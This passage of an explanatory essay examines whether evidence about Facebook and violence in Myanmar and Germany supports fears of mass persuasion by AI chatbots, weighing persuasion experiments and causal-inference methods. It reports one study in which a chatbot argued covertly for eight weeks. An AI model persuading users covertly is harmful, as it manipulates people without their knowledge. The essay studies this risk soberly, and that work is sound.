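# What research on social media and violence tells us about mass persuasion by AI

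## The argument from social media to generative AI

Social media platforms such as Facebook, YouTube and TikTok host what their users post and use software called recommender systems to choose and order what each user sees. Journalists, United Nations investigators and some scholars have linked these platforms to offline violence in several countries. The most cited case is Myanmar, where in 2017 the army and allied Buddhist militants, who had spread hatred of the Rohingya on Facebook, drove more than 700,000 members of this Muslim minority into Bangladesh. Since ChatGPT's public release in late 2022, writers have drawn on that history to predict how generative AI, which produces new text, images and sound, will affect whole populations.

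The prediction rests on an inference that runs roughly as follows.

1. Recommender systems helped to cause violence by putting inflammatory posts in front of very large numbers of people.
2. Chatbots change minds more effectively than feeds of posts do.
3. Chatbots are reaching populations as large as those of the platforms.
4. Generative AI therefore threatens violence, or mass manipulation, on a larger scale than social media did.

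Even if the premises are true, the conclusion follows only if social media feeds did their damage by changing minds. If they did it another way, such as by helping people who already agreed find each other, a more persuasive AI is not obviously more dangerous.

### "First contact" and the sceptics

The best-known version of the argument comes from the Center for Humane Technology, which Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin founded to criticise the technology industry's incentives. *The AI Dilemma* (2023), the group's podcast version of a talk from that March, calls social media humanity's "first contact" with AI, which humanity lost, and large language models the second. The group reports 3.6 million views for the talk.

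Harris and Raskin made the case again that month in the New York Times, this time with the historian Yuval Noah Harari. In *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (Harari, Harris and Raskin, 2023), they point out that the "primitive" AI behind news feeds only selected among what humans had written. They think even that was enough to increase polarisation and unravel democracy, so a machine that can write the stories itself should worry us far more. They also say that if shooting were necessary, AI "could make humans pull the trigger" by telling them the right story.

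Harari's book *Nexus* supplies the historical evidence, which comes from Myanmar. In a passage reproduced in Monday Morning Memo's *How Facebook’s Algorithms Fueled Anti-Muslim Hate in Myanmar*, Harari objects to Facebook's admission that it had not done enough to stop people inciting violence on its platform. He argues that the admission blames users and lax moderation and ignores what the company's own software did. The book contrasts Wirathu, whose side won more attention, with Vithuddha, an abbot who sheltered more than eight hundred Muslims and told a mob it would have to kill him too. Harari writes that "the algorithms were the kingmakers" between such people because they determined which posts appeared at the top of the feed and which groups Facebook suggested users join.

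Harari explained the mechanism in Center for Humane Technology's *Yuval Noah Harari*, the transcript of a public conversation with Raskin in October 2024. The companies gave their software the single goal of increasing engagement, and by trial and error on millions of people it learned to do so through outrage. Nobody at Facebook had to want hatred, so the same thing could happen with chatbots whose makers mean well. But Harari also said that history has no repeatable experiments. He was criticizing companies that claim to have tested their AI for safety, but his point applies just as well to the claim about Myanmar, since nobody can rerun 2017 with a different feed.

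Sceptics answer that fears of mass persuasion have often been wrong. One fear was that social media feeds trap people in "filter bubbles", cut off from opposing views, but an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute concludes that the evidence does not show that these bubbles drive polarisation for most users. Another was that messages tailored to individual voters would be especially persuasive. This fear followed the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that used Facebook data to target voters. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), which reports experiments with 76,977 people in Britain, found that personalising a chatbot's messages increased persuasion less than using a bigger model, training it to persuade, or telling it to support its arguments with information. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* argues that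 the alarm before the 2024 elections was also overblown.

The sceptics' positive case is about attention. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, accepts that AI can persuade people but says the hard part is getting them to listen. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, recalls that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted "superhuman persuasion" in 2023. He grants that experiments now show something like it, but finds no sign of it working outside them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says, more cautiously, that real-world evidence remains limited.

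The point about attention seems right for a chatbot that people have to open. But it doesn't answer Harari's worry, because social media feeds already get people's attention.

### What a feed does and what a chatbot does

Engagement-based ranking orders posts by how likely a user is to click, comment, share or keep watching. When someone opens the app, the software gathers candidate posts from friends, groups and pages, and often from strangers. A statistical model trained on past behaviour then estimates the probability that this user will take each kind of action on each post. The software multiplies each probability by a weight the company has chosen, adds up the products for each post and sorts the posts by their totals. It then records what the user does, and the record becomes training data for the model.

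Suppose, with invented numbers, that a like is worth 1 point, a comment 10 and a share 20. A post's score is the sum of these points, each multiplied by the chance that the user reacts that way, and it doesn't depend on whether the post is hateful or true. For a given user, a recipe has a 20% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a comment and a 0.5% chance of a share, so it scores 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.40. A rumour about a crime by a minority has a 5% chance of a like, 5% of a comment and 2% of a share, so it scores 0.05 + 0.50 + 0.40 = 0.95. The rumour ranks higher even though the user is four times as likely to like the recipe. If all three reactions were worth 1 point, the recipe would rank higher, with 0.215 against 0.12.

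Algorithmic amplification is the extra exposure that ranking gives a post, compared with a stated baseline. If a rumour reaches 30,000 people in a ranked feed and would have reached 10,000 in a chronological one, the ranking has amplified it threefold. Ranking can also change what people write. In the Center for Humane Technology conversation, Raskin cites internal Facebook documents disclosed by the whistleblower Frances Haugen. After Facebook began to reward posts that drew comments, political parties in Europe, India and Taiwan told the company that their policy papers now got no engagement and that they had turned to angrier posts.

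A language model in conversation generates its own text instead of promoting other people's posts. It computes a probability for each word or part of a word that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the reply is finished. Its developers have trained it on a vast body of writing and then adjusted it so that its replies score well with human or automatic graders. It ordinarily addresses only the person who started the conversation, and its advantage is that it can answer that person's own objections immediately and at length.

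*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) uses an old distinction from political science between receiving a message and accepting it, since people can't accept a message they haven't received. Social media feeds are very good at getting messages to people, while chatbots seem to be very good at getting people to accept them. By Simon's account, once Chen and colleagues include the cost of reaching people, persuading a voter costs $48 to $75 by chatbot, compared with $100 by traditional campaigning. On these figures, chatbots are meaningfully cheaper, but not dramatically so.

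How much better chatbots are at getting people to accept a message depends on the comparison. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that models outperform standard campaign advertisements. Simon reports that conversation beat single static messages by 41% to 52%. None of these findings compares chatbots with months of scrolling through a ranked feed, which is the comparison needed to support the second premise.

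There is also the question of whether feeds work by persuasion at all. SSRC's *Online Extremism and Offline Harm*, an essay by Daniel Karell for the Social Science Research Council, sets out three ways in which extremist material online could lead to violence. It can help people coordinate. It can change their preferences, so that someone who did not hate begins to. Or it can change their sense of what is socially acceptable, so that someone who already hated feels free to act. Karell reads the early evidence as favouring social norms over preferences. If that is correct, it is awkward for the analogy, because persuasion experiments measure changed opinions, and a private chat shows nobody what their neighbours will tolerate. (A chatbot could of course tell users that everyone agrees with them.)

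### Four possible causes

"Social media caused violence" can mean several things. The cause might be access to a platform, which lets people reach others they could not easily reach before. It might be the ranking of the feed, as Harari holds. Or it might be the content, which somebody had to write and which could have spread by radio or leaflet. A fourth possible cause, conversation with a machine, played no part in the events of 2017.

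Researchers can separate the effects of access, ranking, content and conversation by changing one while holding the others fixed. They can study access by comparing places with and without the platform, and ranking by changing only the order of posts. They can test content by removing hateful posts without changing the ranking, and conversation by giving some people a chatbot that argues and others one that doesn't. A study that finds more violence where more people use Facebook has, at best, found the combined effect of access and everything that comes with it.

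*'We Want You To Be A Proud Boy'* (Barrett, Jackson and Hendrix, 2024), a report from New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, is the broadest review of this literature. It draws on more than 400 studies and concludes that people exploit social media to facilitate political intimidation and violence, but that the platforms are not the sole or even the primary cause. The word "facilitate" covers different causes that are easy to confuse. Ranking was the cause when Facebook recommended groups devoted to the QAnon conspiracy theory to people who liked other conspiracy theories. When Hindu nationalists in India used WhatsApp to persecute Muslims, the causes were access and content, since WhatsApp is a messaging app and had no engagement-ranked feed.

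YouTube falls in between. Barrett and colleagues think it contributes mainly by letting people already drawn to extremism find what they are looking for. They cite a 2023 study led from Dartmouth College in which users rarely saw or followed recommendations to extremist videos unless they sought such material out. TikTok relies most on ranking, because its main page draws on videos from outside the user's network.

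The report describes the mechanisms well but doesn't measure how large their effects are. The political scientist Thomas Zeitzoff told Barrett and colleagues, "There is an effect; it's about the effect's size." Some of the report's support is expert opinion, such as a survey of 158 specialists in which 84% agreed that the internet has made it easier to plan attacks or mobilise to violence.

### How a study can support a causal claim

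To measure the size of an effect, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without the supposed cause. Research on media and violence mostly uses four designs to do this. The numbers below are invented unless a study is named.

A natural experiment uses an event outside the subjects' control. Suppose a province averages 10 attacks in a normal week and 7 in a week when a damaged cable takes a social media platform offline. If the cable fails for reasons unrelated to violence, the platform accounts for about 3 attacks a week. A shutdown that a government orders because it expects a riot would not meet that condition.

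Difference-in-differences compares how much different groups change over time. For example, if attacks rise from 10 to 16 a year in a town with heavy use of the platform, and from 8 to 11 in a town with light use, the increases are 6 and 3, so the estimated effect is 3 extra attacks a year. This removes the effect of anything that always made the first town more violent, and of anything that affected both towns equally. The method assumes that attacks would have changed by the same amount in both towns without the platform.

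An instrumental variable is a source of variation in the cause under study that affects the outcome only through that cause. Suppose hills block the phone signal in some villages, so that 20% of people there use the platform, compared with 60% in otherwise similar villages. There are 8 attacks per hundred villages where the signal is blocked and 10 where it isn't. Dividing the difference in attacks by the difference in use gives 2 / 0.4 = 5 extra attacks per hundred villages if use rose from 0% to 100%. This estimate would be wrong if the hills also kept out armed gangs, because the gangs could account for some of the difference in attacks.

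A randomised experiment assigns people to groups by chance. For example, two groups might both start with an average agreement of 40 out of 100 with some policy. One group talks to a chatbot that argues for the policy and ends at 53, while the other chats about something neutral and ends at 41. The effect is 12 points, and because people were assigned by chance, little besides the chatbot's argument can explain it. In a real experiment of this kind by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI moved opinion about 13 points more than a neutral chat did, and elite debaters moved it 8.3 points more.

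Studies that use different scales often report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how spread out people's answers are. If answers on a 100-point scale have an SD of 25, an effect of 0.36 SD is 9 points, enough to move a person from the middle of the population to about the 64th percentile. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports that one openly persuasive conversation moved opinion by 0.36 SD. Eight weeks with a chatbot that argued covertly whenever the topic came up moved it by 0.034 SD, which would be less than one point on the same scale. On a yes-or-no version of the question, the effects were 21 and 1 percentage points, but there is no formula for converting these changes in opinion into a number of assaults.

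### Why violence is hard to study

Randomised experiments are the best way to establish causes, but they are nearly useless for studying violence. Suppose 1 person in 100,000 commits a political attack in a given year, and a certain kind of feed raises that rate by half. In a year-long experiment with 20,000 people in each group, one group would average 0.2 attacks and the other 0.3. Researchers would need nearly eight million people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Ethics boards also would not approve a trial designed to test whether a feed leads people to kill each other.

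Violence also comes in clusters. A riot with 200 participants is closer to one observation than to 200, because the participants provoke each other. A person who has never opened the app may join because of a neighbour who has, so researchers can't cleanly separate a treated group from an untreated one. Much of the research therefore compares towns or counties, but the location data are incomplete. As Karell notes, police files and news reports usually show where an attack took place, but researchers seldom know where people read the posts that might have prompted it.

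Studies that start from the attackers have the same problem. Barrett and colleagues describe a study of 235 convicted terrorists in British prisons, which could show that social media played a growing part in their radicalisation but not whether they would have been radicalised without it, because nobody can assemble a matching group of similar extremists who never saw such material. The same people also watch television and listen to politicians. If a clip from a cable channel reaches someone through Twitter and repeats a politician's lie, it is hard to tell whether the channel, Twitter or the politician persuaded them.

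So experimenters measure something that they hope comes before violence, most often affective polarisation, which is dislike of the other political side rather than disagreement with its policies. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay defends this choice because hostility between groups builds up long before anyone is hurt. It also warns that short studies of average users can miss a process that takes years and affects an unusually vulnerable few. Both points seem fair, so an experiment that finds no change in affective polarisation after two months doesn't rule out that the platform contributes to violence. Nor would a change prove that it does, since strong courts and trusted institutions can prevent violence even where political sides hate each other.

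## Myanmar: what investigators, surveys and statistics found

On 25 August 2017 a Rohingya armed group attacked security posts in northern Rakhine State, in western Myanmar. Over the following months the army attacked Rohingya villages across the region. *The Social Atrocity* (Amnesty International, 2022), which examines Facebook's part in the violence, describes soldiers killing thousands of people, raping women and girls and burning hundreds of villages, often with the help of local vigilantes. More than 80% of the Rohingya in northern Rakhine fled. The exact death toll is unknown. *Facebook's Role in the Genocide in Myanmar* (Douek, 2018) reports that a UN fact-finding mission put it above 10,000, while *Poverty and Prejudice Before Genocide* (Courtin, Nellis and Weaver, 2023) gives a range of 6,700 to 43,000. The mission called for members of the army to be investigated and prosecuted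 for genocide.

*Social Media Alone Isn't Making Us More Intolerant* (Samet, Arriola and Matanock, 2025) notes that the army had carried out similar campaigns against the Rohingya in 1978 and 1991–92. In 2012, Buddhist mobs attacked Rohingya villages, schools and mosques. Nearly 200 Rohingya died and roughly 140,000 people lost their homes, according to *Information and Communication Technology and Ethnic Conflict in Myanmar* (Bergren and Bailard, 2017). Hardly anyone was online at the time, because a SIM card could cost as much as $2,000.

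Facebook use in Myanmar grew very quickly after foreign mobile operators entered the market in 2014 and the price of a SIM card fell to about $1.50. An article in Melbourne Asia Review gives estimates of 1.2 million Facebook users in 2014 and 21 million in January 2019, by which time Facebook had more than 99% of the country's social media market. *The Role of Social Media in Fomenting Violence* (Rio, 2020) gives a figure of about 18 million active users in August 2017, out of a population of 53 million. Phones came with the app already installed, and shop clerks would set up an account for a small fee. In 2018, Myanmar's parliament announced the election of a new president as a Facebook event.

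This near-monopoly is one reason to take the accusation against Facebook seriously. Fink (2018), in *Dangerous Speech, Anti-Muslim Violence, and Facebook in Myanmar*, argues that hateful words do little harm when they come from a marginal figure and the audience has other sources of information. In Myanmar the speakers were often monks and generals, and many people had no other source they trusted. But Facebook spread almost everywhere in the country within about three years, at the same time as elections, a freer press and an organised Buddhist nationalist movement, so it is hard to say what Myanmar would have looked like without it.

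### What the investigators concluded

The UN's *Report of the Detailed Findings of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* on Myanmar (2018) attributes the violations mainly to the security forces, particularly the army. In passages that Amnesty International quotes, the Mission also had "no doubt" that hate speech, on Facebook and elsewhere, had significantly increased tension and contributed to a climate in which people might be more receptive to calls for violence. It called the role of social media "significant" and the link between hate speech and real attacks "more than circumstantial". UN investigators also used the stronger phrase "determining role", though Samet and colleagues note that the investigators admitted they did not fully understand how the platform had played that role. The Mission asked for an independent and thorough study of how far Facebook posts had led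 to violence.

In some cases, an attack can almost be traced to a particular post or message. In July 2014 a viral post falsely accused two Muslim men in Mandalay of raping a Buddhist girl. Deadly riots followed, and the authorities temporarily blocked Facebook. In September 2017, while the army was burning villages in Rakhine, two rumours spread across the country through Facebook Messenger. Buddhists received warnings that Muslims would launch a jihad on 11 September, and Muslims received warnings that Buddhist nationalists would attack them that day. According to press reports cited by Amnesty International, mobs in the towns of Magway and Taungdwingyi then attacked a mosque and Muslims' houses and shops.

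These cases are good evidence that rumours on Facebook's services could set off a riot, but weaker evidence about Facebook's role in the campaign in Rakhine, where soldiers did most of the killing under orders. Users forwarded the September rumours to each other as private messages, so their spread depended on access to the service and the content of the messages, and the ranking of the feed had little effect.

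Facebook commissioned the next inquiry from BSR, a non-profit organisation that advises companies on human rights. BSR's staff visited Myanmar twice, consulted about 60 people and interviewed Facebook employees. BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) describes a minority of users exploiting the platform to incite offline violence. When Facebook (2018) published the assessment, it accepted the conclusion that it had not done enough before that year to prevent this. That admission falls short of a confession that Facebook caused the violence, though it is often cited as one. BSR stated that its work was neither an audit nor a fact-finding mission about human rights violations, and it didn't try to estimate how much violence would have happened anyway.

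BSR also stressed conditions in the country, such as weak rule of law and people's inexperience with the internet. Deejay, Wells and colleagues (2024) object to such explanations in *Bad adopters or bad proponents of technology?*, arguing that treating Myanmar as a "bad adopter" hides the role of companies that promoted their products there with utopian promises. I think both can be true, because a company that enters a country knowing that its users are new to the internet takes on the resulting risks.

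Amnesty International went furthest, concluding that Meta, Facebook's parent company, "substantially contributed" to the harm the Rohingya suffered and that its algorithms "proactively amplified" incitement. Amnesty interviewed ten Rohingya activists and refugees and twelve others, including former Meta staff, and analysed the internal documents that Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021. Meta told Amnesty that it could not discuss the period before 2017 because of pending lawsuits.

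### Moderation and ranking

The evidence that Facebook failed to remove hateful posts is strong. In mid-2014, Facebook had a single Burmese-speaking moderator for Myanmar. One Rohingya educator told Amnesty International that he had reported posts more than 100 times without result. Rio, who then worked for a technology hub in Myanmar, ran a test with colleagues and found that Facebook took more than 48 hours to respond to most of their reports, if anyone reviewed them at all.

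The UN Mission had the same experience when it reported a post that called a human rights defender a "national traitor" for allegedly cooperating with the Mission. People commenting on the post were calling for him to be killed. Facebook replied four times that the post didn't break its rules. The post came down several weeks later, after the Mission turned to a personal contact at the company. Months afterwards, the Mission found at least 16 copies of it.

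Chris Sidoti, one of the Mission's three experts, told Amnesty International that the Mission had no information about how Facebook's ranking algorithms worked, and it did not consider them. By Amnesty's account, BSR did not directly address them either. BSR did recommend that Facebook research how hate speech was being distributed in Myanmar, which suggests that the question was still open in late 2018. So the UN's findings, which people cite most, support the claim that hateful content on Facebook mattered, but not Harari's more specific claim that the algorithms were the kingmakers.

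That claim rests mainly on evidence that Amnesty International collected. The evidence closest to the events concerns digital stickers with a flower motif, which Facebook released after the Mandalay riots so that users could put them on hateful posts to object to them. Activists noticed that the software seemed to count each sticker as a sign that people were enjoying the post, and showed it to more people. One would expect this from engagement-based ranking, because a formula that adds up reactions counts an objection the same as approval. But nobody outside the company measured how much further the posts spread.

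An aid worker who lived in Myanmar from 2013 to 2018 also said that the most hateful comments drew the most reactions and so appeared first, while nobody promoting calm was visible. Rio found that the army and Ma Ba Tha, the main Buddhist nationalist organisation, used clickbait headlines, requests for shares and mass tagging of accounts, apparently to make the news feed show their posts to more people. If so, they at least believed that they could exploit the ranking.

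The numbers in the leaked documents are of limited use. Facebook's researchers wrote in a 2016 presentation that its recommendation tools accounted for 64% of all joins to extremist groups. The presentation discussed large political groups in Germany, and the figure is not specific to Myanmar. Another document does concern Myanmar, but it dates from 2020. It reports that more than 70% of the views of a video of Wirathu, an anti-Muslim monk whom Facebook had banned two years earlier, came from "chaining", in which the software automatically plays another video when one ends.

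Chaining accounted for 70% of the views of Wirathu's video. The same document puts it at 53% of all the time people in Myanmar spent on Facebook video, or 40% in another passage. Views and viewing time are different measures, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that Wirathu's video depended on recommendations more than the average video did, though perhaps not enormously more. The figures do not show how many people would have watched it in a feed without recommendations. They do show that Facebook's software was promoting a man whom the company's own rules excluded, three years after the expulsion of the Rohingya.

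### The army as author

In October 2018 the New York Times reported that the army had run a covert operation on Facebook for years, with as many as 700 people working in shifts. They built up pages about entertainment and beauty that had no visible link to the army, then used them to spread propaganda. The pages that Facebook removed after the report had about 1.35 million followers in total. Douek argues that this complicates the usual story, because a government deliberately exploiting a platform is a different problem from a platform whose design makes ordinary users more hateful, and the remedies differ too.

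Douek also cites researchers' estimate that two-thirds of the hate speech on Facebook in Myanmar began with the army. Some of the users who posted the rest might never have written anything hateful without the army's encouragement. The army might still have spread hate speech without Facebook. State media ran an opinion piece in November 2016 that called the Rohingya "human fleas", and Rio describes a long tradition of propaganda by pamphlet, magazine, DVD and sermon, to which Facebook added speed, reach and cheap targeting. Wirathu said in 2016 that without the internet not many people would have known his opinions. He was not a neutral judge of his own influence, but he had been giving sermons and writing books for years, so he could compare their reach with the internet's.

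Rio finds it difficult to tie what happened in northern Rakhine to individual pieces of Facebook content, but thinks the campaigns "undoubtedly" helped to create an enabling environment for the crackdown. Her evidence is that the public overwhelmingly supported the army, and that many people saw the army as justified because of what they had read on Facebook for years. The support seems real, and researchers have used surveys and statistics to try to find out whether Facebook produced it.

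### Conflict where there was a phone signal

If Facebook increased ethnic violence, one might expect more of it in places where people could use Facebook. *When Facebook Is the Internet* (Tähtinen, 2024), a working paper from the ifo Institute in Munich, tests this by using mobile phone coverage as a proxy for access to Facebook. People in Myanmar went online mostly by phone and mostly through the Facebook app, so coverage there brought Facebook and little else of the internet. In most countries, it would also have brought search engines, news sites and rival platforms. This makes Myanmar an unusually good place to separate the effect of social media from that of the internet in general, though not from the effect of being able to make phone calls.

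Tähtinen found no association between social media access and either the probability or the intensity of ethnic conflict in a place, despite the evidence of a hate campaign on Facebook. The exception was variation related to the Rohingya crisis, where "suggestive evidence" linked Facebook availability to a slightly higher probability of conflict.

In an earlier draft under the same title, Tähtinen (2021) concluded instead that social media had on average reduced conflict, although regional differences suggested that inflammatory posts might escalate it where ethnic tensions were already high. The analysis combined local differences in coverage with a sudden change in Facebook's availability. To estimate cause and effect, Tähtinen had to assume that coverage varied for reasons unrelated to conflict.

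The earlier version reported an average reduction in violence, but the 2024 version found no association on average and described its results as associations rather than effects. The research therefore no longer supports the claim that Facebook made Myanmar more peaceful. Neither version found a general increase in violence, though both found hints of trouble in the most tense areas. Tähtinen (2024) has published the data and code in *Replication data for When Facebook is the Internet*, so other researchers can check how much the results depend on the choices made in the analysis.

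An older study by Bergren and Bailard had a broadly similar result. They compared the territories of Myanmar's ethnic groups before and after mobile phones became affordable, expecting cheap communication to help the groups organise against the state. They found only marginal support for this, and more often the groups with better coverage fought less. But they measured violence by ethnic groups against the state, so the study provides almost no evidence about violence by the state against an ethnic group.

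Tähtinen's design has a related problem that matters a great deal for 2017. It compares places, so it can detect an effect of Facebook only if the effect is stronger where people have Facebook. That is plausible for a riot, in which neighbours read a rumour and go out to burn a shop, but much less plausible for an army, which sends soldiers from elsewhere to wherever its targets live.

A comparison of villages with and without a phone signal can't detect the effect of a change in national opinion, because that change affects the whole country equally. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without Facebook the army would have attacked 10 of every 100 Rohingya villages, whether or not they had a signal. With Facebook, years of propaganda win over the public in Yangon and Mandalay, the generals conclude that nobody will object, and they attack 20 of every 100 villages in both groups. The comparison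 finds an effect of zero, although Facebook has doubled the number of villages attacked.

The suggestive increase in the Rohingya setting could mislead in the other direction. Phone masts tend to stand near roads and towns, and soldiers travel by road. People with a signal can also report an attack more easily, so a database of conflict events may miss more of the attacks in places without one. And the Rohingya crisis was to a large extent a single military campaign, so the burned villages are not independent observations. The result does fit the accounts of local vigilantes who joined in, and who may well have read the rumours on their phones. It just isn't strong enough to establish that they did so because of them. (The internet shutdown after the 2021 coup interrupted access much more abruptly, but it concerns a different conflict.)

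I therefore think the null result is fairly good evidence against the claim that access to Facebook set neighbours against each other all over Myanmar, but almost no evidence against the claim about the army.

### Were Facebook users more intolerant?

If propaganda on Facebook worked by making the public hate Muslims, its effects should show up in people's attitudes, regardless of where the violence took place. In 2018 Samet and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of 4,280 people across all 14 of Myanmar's states and regions. They asked whether it was acceptable to work with, live near or marry someone of a different ethnicity or religion. Intolerance was high overall, but it was highest among people who used the internet least. Among internet users, those who used Facebook more often were no more intolerant than the rest.

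The researchers' explanation is that Facebook users were younger, more urban and better educated than other people in Myanmar. This is sensible, but those differences also limit what the survey can show. Suppose 40% of the people who joined Facebook would have been intolerant without it, using it raised this to 50%, and 60% of the people who never joined were intolerant. A survey would find that Facebook users were more tolerant than non-users, even though Facebook had made them less tolerant.

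The finding about frequency of use is somewhat harder to explain away. If the feed were steadily making people more hateful, heavy users would probably be more hateful than light users. But heavy users may differ from light users in age and education, and people without accounts heard what was on Facebook from friends and relatives, which would narrow any gap between them and users. The survey also took place after the expulsion, so it can't show how attitudes changed as Facebook spread.

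Courtin and colleagues use better-timed data, a face-to-face survey of about 22,000 people conducted between 2015 and 2017, to study which township characteristics were associated with hostility to Muslims among Buddhist residents. Poverty was the best predictor. Buddhists in the poorest township were 14.5 to 24.6 percentage points more likely than those in the richest to give wholly intolerant answers about accepting Muslims in various social roles. Close elections, past violence and the local presence of people who stir up ethnic conflict did not consistently predict hostility.

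Poverty did not reliably predict hostility to Christians, so the researchers suspect that poor Buddhists were blaming Muslims in particular for their troubles, not simply competing with every minority for jobs. They stress that the study was not designed to isolate causes. It did not test the effect of Facebook either, but it makes the pattern that Samet and colleagues found less surprising, since poor people were presumably also less likely to own a smartphone. Together, the two surveys make it hard to believe that Facebook was the main source of anti-Muslim feeling in Myanmar. They can't rule out that it made a minority of people much more extreme, or that it gave people who were already hostile a new reason to think the army should act, because a question about accepting a Muslim neighbour doesn't measure approval of burning Muslim villages.

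### Threats against dissenters

Both the accusation and the surveys focus on what people thought of the Rohingya. Schissler (2024), in *Beyond Hate Speech and Misinformation*, considers this too narrow. He worked in Myanmar during the five years before the attacks, and in 2014 he warned that echo chambers on social media could strengthen the justifications for mass violence. He says hateful posts warrant action whether or not anyone can prove they caused violence. But he points out that nearly all the analyses look only at posts about the victims, and that Myanmar has nonetheless become a template for explaining other cases and even for arguments about AI.

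Scholars of genocide have long held that, besides hatred of the victims, mass killing requires the rest of the perpetrators' own group to help or at least keep out of the way. Schissler uses the term "in-group policing" for the process that defines what a loyal member of the majority is supposed to support, which can include branding objectors as traitors and threatening them. On this view, Facebook's distinctive contribution may have been to make such threats public. Unlike a state newspaper denouncing a critic, Facebook can show readers hundreds of ordinary people demanding the critic's death.

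A hypothetical town of 100 Buddhists shows why this might matter. Thirty want the Muslims gone, and the other 70 would rather leave them alone. One of the 70 says so on Facebook, and within hours dozens of people are calling him a traitor and publishing his address. The other 69 read the comments and decide to keep quiet. Each also notices that nobody else has spoken up, and may conclude that the whole town agrees with the 30. The 30 would now meet no resistance, even though nobody's opinion of Muslims has changed.

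A survey of private attitudes in this town would find that most people were tolerant. So Schissler's argument doesn't contradict the findings of Samet and colleagues, and it would explain how Facebook could have contributed to violence even if its users were no more hateful than anyone else. It also fits the possibility Karell raises, that online material changes people's sense of what is acceptable more than it changes what they want.

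Other sources describe incidents that fit the argument. The post the UN Mission struggled to have removed attacked someone for allegedly helping investigators, and one commenter wanted government officials placed inside non-governmental organisations. Rio describes the army and Ma Ba Tha using Facebook to monitor, discredit and attack their critics, and says this led people to censor themselves and allowed the two groups to dominate public debate. If people were afraid to disagree, some of the overwhelming public support for the army that she reports may have been silence that observers mistook for agreement.

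The argument is weakened by the many other sources of fear in Myanmar. The country had been a military dictatorship for five decades, and the authorities jailed two Reuters journalists who documented a massacre of ten Rohingya. People had good reasons to keep quiet before anyone threatened them on Facebook. Schissler relies on new interpretations of public evidence and his own observations in the country, which is a reasonable way to identify a mechanism but not to measure it. To measure it, researchers would need to compare people who saw critics under attack with similar people who didn't, and find out whether the first group became less willing to speak up or to shelter Muslims.

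It is also unclear how much the army depended on civilian consent. Its campaigns of 1978 and 1991–92 went ahead without any intimidation on Facebook. Public opinion may have mattered more in 2017, when the army shared power with an elected government that wanted to be re-elected, and it plainly mattered to the vigilantes, who had to live among their neighbours afterwards. Even if Schissler is right, ranking was not necessarily to blame, because a threat in a public comment with a large audience is enough to frighten people. Ranking would have made the intimidation worse if it pushed the most vicious comments to the top, as the aid worker remembered, but that is one person's recollection.

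### Ethiopia and Sri Lanka

Writers often mention Ethiopia and Sri Lanka alongside Myanmar, and stronger evidence from either country would help the case against the platforms. *The Interaction of Mass Media and Social Media in Fuelling Ethnic Violence*, published by the South African conflict-resolution organisation ACCORD, argues that mass media and social media create narratives together in Ethiopia. That is plausible, but it makes the separate effect of social media harder to estimate. In Sri Lanka, the government blocked Facebook and other services during anti-Muslim riots in March 2018. The block was a response to the riots, and the government also sent in troops and declared a curfew, so a fall in violence afterwards would not show that the block had worked.

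## Social media use and hate crime in Germany, Russia and the United States

Researchers can learn more from a platform's accidental outages than from a government's decision to block it. More than a million refugees reached Germany in 2015 and 2016, and attacks on them became frequent. Over the same period, Facebook went down nationwide several times, and some towns had internet problems that lasted for days. The economists Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz, then doctoral students at the University of Warwick, used these outages to investigate whether Facebook had contributed to the attacks.

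Müller and Schwarz's study is the best known of the few studies that measure violence instead of attitudes. They also co-wrote most of the others discussed here.

### Attacks on refugees in Germany

*Fanning the Flames of Hate* (Müller and Schwarz, 2019, prepublication draft) uses data on 3,335 incidents against refugees that two German non-profit organisations recorded between January 2015 and early 2017. Two-thirds were property damage, and the rest included 534 assaults, 225 cases of arson and 339 incidents at demonstrations. Müller and Schwarz sorted the incidents by municipality and week, across 4,466 municipalities and 111 weeks.

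They also needed to know how many people in each municipality used Facebook, but they knew of no survey with figures for areas smaller than Germany's 16 states. As a substitute, they used the Facebook page of Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party with more Facebook followers than any other German party. They identified 93,806 people who had posted, commented or liked something there, and found a place of residence for 39,632 of them. The average municipality had about three such users per 10,000 residents. To measure how heated the debate about refugees was each week, they counted the posts on the page, from anywhere in Germany, that contained the German word for refugee, which averaged 84 a week.

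With their main regression, they test whether attacks rise more in heated weeks in the municipalities that have more of these users. In symbols:

A(m,w) = β · U(m) · P(w) + γ · X(m) · P(w) + a(m) + b(w) + e(m,w)

Here A(m,w) is the number of attacks in municipality m in week w, divided by the number of refugees living there. U(m) is the number of AfD page users per resident, and P(w) is the nationwide number of posts about refugees that week. X(m) represents other characteristics of the municipality, such as income, education and the AfD's vote share. The constant a(m) accounts for whatever makes a municipality consistently more violent, and b(w) accounts for whatever raises attacks everywhere in the same week, such as a crime in the news. The error term e(m,w) is what remains unexplained.

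The coefficient of interest, β, is similar to a difference-in-differences estimate. It measures how much more the number of attacks rises from quiet weeks to heated ones in municipalities with more AfD page users than in those with fewer.

Müller and Schwarz estimate β at 0.369, after multiplying it by 10,000 for readability. They illustrate its size with Bochum and Hannover, which are about one standard deviation apart in AfD page users. They compare a week with posts one standard deviation above average to a week one standard deviation below, a gap of about 123 posts. The extra increase in the city with more users is 0.369 × 123 × 2.86 / 10,000, or about 0.013 attacks per 10,000 refugees, which is about 35% of the overall average of 0.038. With all 29 control variables, β falls to 0.285. The link holds for arson, assault and property damage but not for incidents at demonstrations.

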